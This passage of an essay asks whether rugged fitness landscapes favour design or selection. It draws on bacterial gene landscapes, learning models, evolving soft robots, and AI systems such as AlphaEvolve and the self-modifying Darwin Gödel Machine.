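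The evidence is indirect. If inventors rarely combine a component with others, the reason may be that it is new or specialised rather than that it interacts strongly with them. Patents also leave out most failures, so they don't show how many leaps inspired by science failed. Still, the argument predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if strong interactions reduce inventors' foresight as quickly as they increase its value.

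### Rugged landscapes that populations can climb

The other half of the argument, that selection, which has no foresight, gets stuck on low peaks, is weaker than it looks. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine letters of a gene in *E. coli*. The gene makes an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, and some changes to the gene make the bacteria resistant. Nine letters allow 262,144 variants, and the researchers measured the fitness of 99.7 per cent of them by growing the bacteria in the antibiotic and tracking which variants became more common.

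Most variants hardly worked, so Papkou and colleagues analysed a connected network of 135,178 variants, made up of the working ones and their immediate neighbours. It has 514 peaks, of which 408 are less fit than the original bacterium and only 74 are high. Even so, more than three-quarters of the simulated populations reached a high peak. A typical high peak can be reached by uphill steps from 93,597 variants, compared with only 28 for a typical low peak.

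High peaks are accessible partly because there are many ways to approach them. A variant that differs from a peak in nine letters can reach it by 362,880 shortest routes, one for each order of making the nine changes. Only about 1 per cent of these routes go uphill all the way, but that is still about 3,600 routes. On average, the shortest uphill route to a high peak is 6.65 steps long, compared with 6.06 if no detours around valleys were needed.

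Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, doubt that this result holds generally. Papkou and colleagues had thought that a completely random landscape would have about as many peaks as theirs. Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values of the working variants and got 1,487 peaks on average, nearly three times as many as in the real landscape, which is therefore far from random. They then simulated climbs on six measured landscapes, including this one. The share of climbs that ended on the highest 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent.

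Li and Zhang found that this share fell from 96 to 26 per cent as they made artificial landscapes more rugged. On completely random landscapes it was about 25 per cent, whatever their size. Ruggedness therefore obstructs selection, though even on a random landscape climbs reach high peaks more often than the number of such peaks would suggest. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* describes three rugged landscapes on which only a minority of climbs reached high peaks, but almost three times as many as on shuffled versions.

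A low peak count can also mislead. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis*, simulated organisms whose genes affect their traits through several layers of interactions, and some of the resulting landscapes had few peaks but were still hard to climb. However, Chaturvedi counted a route as open only if every step raised fitness, although most mutations in the model have no effect on fitness. A population that drifted through these neutral mutations might find more routes.

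### Neutral paths around valleys

In 2022, Sam Greenbury and colleagues studied computer models of how RNA molecules fold, how proteins fold and how proteins assemble into larger complexes. They assigned fitness to the resulting shapes at random, which one would expect to produce a very rugged landscape, and found that a population could still reach the fittest shape from almost any other without ever losing fitness. Neutral changes make this possible by letting the population drift among sequences that produce the same shape, as in the earlier RNA example.

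van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, had already calculated how long such detours take compared with crossing a valley. The time to cross a valley grows roughly exponentially with its width, meaning the number of mutations needed, but only slowly with its depth. Neutral paths are faster by orders of magnitude. If there is no neutral path, a population will most likely cross where the valley is narrowest, not where it is shallowest.

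The earlier two-gene example, in which the better combination arises about once in five million births, shows why width matters so much. Raising the intermediates' disadvantage from 10 to 50 per cent makes the wait about five times as long. Requiring a third mutation instead makes it more than 300 times as long, or about 1.7 billion births. A population of 5,000 would then need about 330,000 generations, but only about a thousand if the intermediates had no disadvantage.

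A population can go round a valley that has a neutral path, and a large population can cross a narrow valley, so designers are most useful at wide valleys with no way round. Many apparent valleys between neural networks do have a way round, along paths of low loss, although it takes a directed algorithm to follow them.

### When designers face the same peaks

A designer without a good theory gets stuck on the same local peaks as selection. On a completely random landscape no theory is possible, because the fitness of the designs already tried provides no information about the rest. Design therefore fails there, as selection does. After 1,000 trials, the next new design has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the best so far, however it was chosen.

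A designer can predict the effects of combined changes only if the changes interact in a regular pattern. Measurements of the *E. coli* enzyme suggest that such a pattern can exist even in a rugged landscape. According to the review *How far can you go?*, a model trained on about 1,400 of the working variants (7.8 per cent) achieved 90 per cent of the predictive power available from the data. A designer who had measured those variants could therefore predict the fitness of many others without making them, including some on the far side of a valley.

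AI developers have partial theories of this kind. They can estimate fairly well how the loss will fall as they add computing power, but they predict the effects of single components less reliably, as the harmful components in Spiro's collection show. A developer who changes five components at once and gets a bad result may not know whether the whole idea was wrong or only one part of it.

### Learning as a way of smoothing the landscape

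Even if nobody has a theory, learning can create a slope in a flat landscape. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the classic demonstration in 1987. They imagined organisms with 20 connections in their brains, each either on or off. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings was of any use, so the landscape was a single spike on a flat plain. A population of 1,000 organisms with random, fixed connections would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one with the right setting.

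Hinton and Nowlan then made some connections learnable. On average, genes fixed a quarter of the connections as on and a quarter as off, and the organism set the other half by trial and error, with 1,000 tries in its lifetime. An organism could now succeed if none of its fixed connections was wrong and it found the right settings for the rest within those tries. This made success nearly 600 times as likely, so a first generation of 1,000 organisms had about a 40 per cent chance of including a successful one.

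More importantly, selection can now favour organisms with more correct genes. An organism with ten connections left to learn has 1,024 settings to search, and one with nine has 512. Each additional correct gene halves the search, and organisms that finish sooner have more offspring. Selection can therefore add the correct genes one by one, although no organism passes on what it learned.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. II. Developmental variability and evolutionary rate*, explains the general principle. Organisms with the same genes develop somewhat differently, through learning or chance. Let x̄ be the average trait that a set of genes produces, p(x|x̄) the probability that an individual with those genes ends up with trait x, and f(x) the fitness of that trait. Selection on the genes depends on their average fitness

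F(x̄) = Σ p(x|x̄) f(x)

where the sum runs over all the traits. Averaging lowers the peaks of f and fills in its valleys.

In Frank's example, f has three evenly spaced peaks with heights in the ratio 1 to 4 to 13. If individuals vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.4 times the distance between peaks, F has only one peak, and a population can climb to it from anywhere. But this peak is only about 36 per cent as high as the tallest peak of f, because many individuals miss the best trait.

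This drawback can become prohibitive when there are more traits. Frank adds a second trait that works well only within a range of values a tenth as wide as the peaks. If individuals vary as much in this trait as in the other, the new peak is only about 1.3 per cent as high as the tallest original one, and well below the lowest. Random variation is therefore a poor way to smooth a landscape with many dimensions, unless most of them have little effect on fitness. Qiu and colleagues' success with noisy copies of language models suggests that most of a model's weights often do have little effect.

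### Robots that had to learn with new bodies

Learning can also make a smooth landscape look rugged if selection acts too soon. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, simulated soft robots made of up to nine blocks in a three-by-three grid. Some blocks are passive, and a small neural network, the robot's brain, makes the others stretch horizontally or vertically. The robots' task is to move across flat ground as quickly as possible.

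Mertan and Cheney trained brains for all 1,305,840 usable robot bodies and recorded each body's best performance. They then ran three evolutionary methods that changed bodies and brains together, 100 times each, for 10,000 generations. Only 308 bodies were near-optimal, and the methods found one in 17, 22 and 13 runs. Many searches stopped even though changing a single block would have led to a better body. This happened in 38 runs of MAP-Elites, a method that keeps an archive of the best robot of each of several types, and in 78 and 57 runs of the other two.

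When Mertan and Cheney gave each body the score it could reach with a well-trained brain, evolution consistently found near-optimal bodies, using half the population and a tenth of the generations of the original runs. This shows that the landscape of bodies was not the obstacle. In the original runs, each new body inherited a brain adapted to its parent's body and usually moved badly at first, so selection discarded it before its brain could adapt. One of the three methods protects robots with new bodies for this reason. It found the best robot of all but had the lowest success rate.

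In Hinton and Nowlan's model, organisms finish learning before selection acts. These robots did not get to finish learning first, so their ability to learn could not smooth the landscape. AI developers may make the same mistake if they test a new network layout with training settings tuned for the old one. The new layout can look like a valley in the landscape when it only needs different settings. A developer who can tune every candidate fully would see a smoother landscape than one who can't.

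Changing bodies and brains together did have one advantage. For two of the five best bodies, Mertan and Cheney found that a new brain trained from scratch was unlikely to perform as well as the brain that had evolved with a series of different bodies. Perhaps the changing bodies moved the brain away from low peaks where training on the final body alone would have stopped.

### Why designers also need slopes

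Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, changes the weights by following the slope of the loss. It is the most strongly directed process in AI development, but it works only on a fairly smooth landscape. In a network of ten billion weights, a step calculated from the slope typically changes the loss 100,000 times as much as a random step of the same length. Where the loss stays flat and then jumps, there is no slope to follow, so gradient descent loses this advantage.

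Developers therefore often use evolutionary search where gradient descent fails. It fails on computer code, for example, because there are no intermediate programs between one version of a line and another, and a single wrong character can stop the whole program. This part of AI practice is the opposite of what we would expect if ruggedness favoured design over selection. Developers can direct every step of training because the loss is smooth, but when they have no slope to follow, they often generate variants, test them and keep the best.

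### AlphaEvolve

The two approaches can be combined. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that evolves computer programs, with language models proposing the mutations. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It takes a parent program from its database, along with several other earlier programs as inspiration.
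2. It gives these to a language model with their scores and asks for an improvement.
3. It applies the suggested edit to the parent and runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail quickly.
4. It stores the new program and its score in the database.

The database combines MAP-Elites with separate "islands" of programs, which resemble Wright's small local groups. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and the scoring program as the fitness function.

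In one test, AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply two grids of numbers with fewer multiplications. For four-by-four grids, the ordinary method needs 64 multiplications and a method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. It also improved on the best known methods for 13 other grid sizes. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time.

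AlphaEvolve searched for the multiplication methods indirectly, by evolving a program that looks for them using gradient descent. Over 15 successive mutations, the program's training method, starting values and loss changed. Gradient descent adjusted the numbers, while selection worked on the code, which has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

People also had to score programs in a way that rewarded gradual improvement. The number of multiplications is a poor score by itself, because a program that nearly always finds a method with 49 gets the same score as one that rarely does. Novikov and colleagues therefore also counted how often a program reached its best result from different random starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid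 solutions. The original argument overlooks this kind of foresight, in which people reshape the landscape until selection can find a program they did not design.

Better guesses also made the search more efficient. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of suggestions from small language models and did no better with larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, and its results improve with better language models, though it also gives the model much more information about earlier attempts. The approach does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system that also uses islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

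### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Selection in AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a given problem, while in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* it improves the coding agents that propose the changes. The latter is named after the Gödel machine, an older idea for a system that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system makes the change and tests it.

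It begins with an archive containing one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring, though every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. The language model inside the agents stays fixed, so only the code around it evolves.

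The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Successful changes included editing part of a file instead of replacing it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

The researchers also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents could not use their new skills to improve the next generation. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other version kept no archive and always modified its latest working agent, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both on each test.

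The second comparison shows that keeping old designs is useful, but not that a large archive is better than keeping only the best agent so far. The version without an archive continued from its latest agent even if that agent was worse than its parent. A stronger baseline would have kept the parent until a better agent appeared.

There is some evidence that the archive helped the system cross valleys. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. But the early tests used at most 60 tasks, so chance alone typically moves a score by about six points, and some of the apparent valleys may have been due to chance.

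The evolved agent also worked with language models that had not been used in its evolution. These are the percentages of SWE-bench tasks it solved.

| Language model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during evolution | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

The evolved code helps every model, but by very different amounts, so there is epistasis between the code and the model but no fitness valley. If the code had worked only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the search would have had to start again with each new language model.

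People still designed the selection process. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it chooses parents or maintains the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit how they modify themselves. In those systems it is harder to distinguish the designer from the thing designed.

### Selection without a population

Arthur, who used a combination lock to show how too much change destroys progress, questions whether selection needs a population. In his account, cumulative selection needs only the random variation, lasting states and memory described earlier, so it can act on a single object that never reproduces. One of his examples is Pando, a grove of aspen trunks that all belong to one organism. New trunks sprout near old ones and survive better in some places than in others, so the shape of the grove adapts to the ground.

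Arthur also includes the training of a neural network. Each step changes the weights s to

s − η∇L

where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the learning rate. He argues that a network far from the best weights faces a steep slope and moves away quickly, while one close to them hardly moves, so good states persist. If he is right, every trained network is a product of selection, even if nobody ever chose between two models.

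This stretches his definition in two ways. First, he defines cumulative selection as a random search, but gradient descent calculates its direction, and only the choice of examples at each step is random. It would still work without that randomness, using every example each time. Second, bad states can persist. In the earlier network that computes |x|, setting both input weights to zero gives the wrong answer for every number except zero. With the usual convention for the slope of ReLU at zero, the slope of the error is also zero there, so training would never change the weights.

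Arthur's broader point is still useful because it separates gradual adaptation from the way organisms achieve it. An AI system can adapt without rivals or offspring. For example, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a task. Such a system may not belong among Godfrey-Smith's paradigm populations, but it can still build one improvement on another.

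Smoothness is still necessary, however. In the harder version of Arthur's model, every intermediate step must be viable, as in the puzzle that turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. The search still succeeds because at least one path exists. Arthur notes that in some cases there may be no path. Removing the population does not create one.

### When ruggedness favours foresight, selection or both

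Ruggedness favours foresight when valleys are wide, have no neutral path around them, and arise from interactions that someone understands. The inventors Fleming and Sorenson studied seem to have been in this position when science explained how their components fitted together. Ruggedness favours selection when nobody can predict the interactions but tests take little time or money and partial successes can be kept. If the interactions have no pattern, neither approach does much better than trying designs at random.

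Even good foresight usually needs selection. If an improvement requires ten changes to be right together, a designer who is right about each one half the time will succeed in one attempt out of 1,024. Blind search would need ten billion attempts, so foresight greatly shortens the search, but the designer still has to test about a thousand designs and recognise the one that succeeds. AlphaEvolve can do this because its tests often take seconds or minutes. A company designing a new base model can't train a thousand full-sized candidates, so it has to rely on better predictions, smaller steps or trials on small models.

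The cost of a test therefore matters as much as the shape of the landscape. A developer with cheap tests could cross a valley by selection, while one with expensive tests would need a theory to cross the same valley. An AI company is often in both positions, because it evolves the code around its models through thousands of quick trials but redesigns the models themselves through a few expensive ones.
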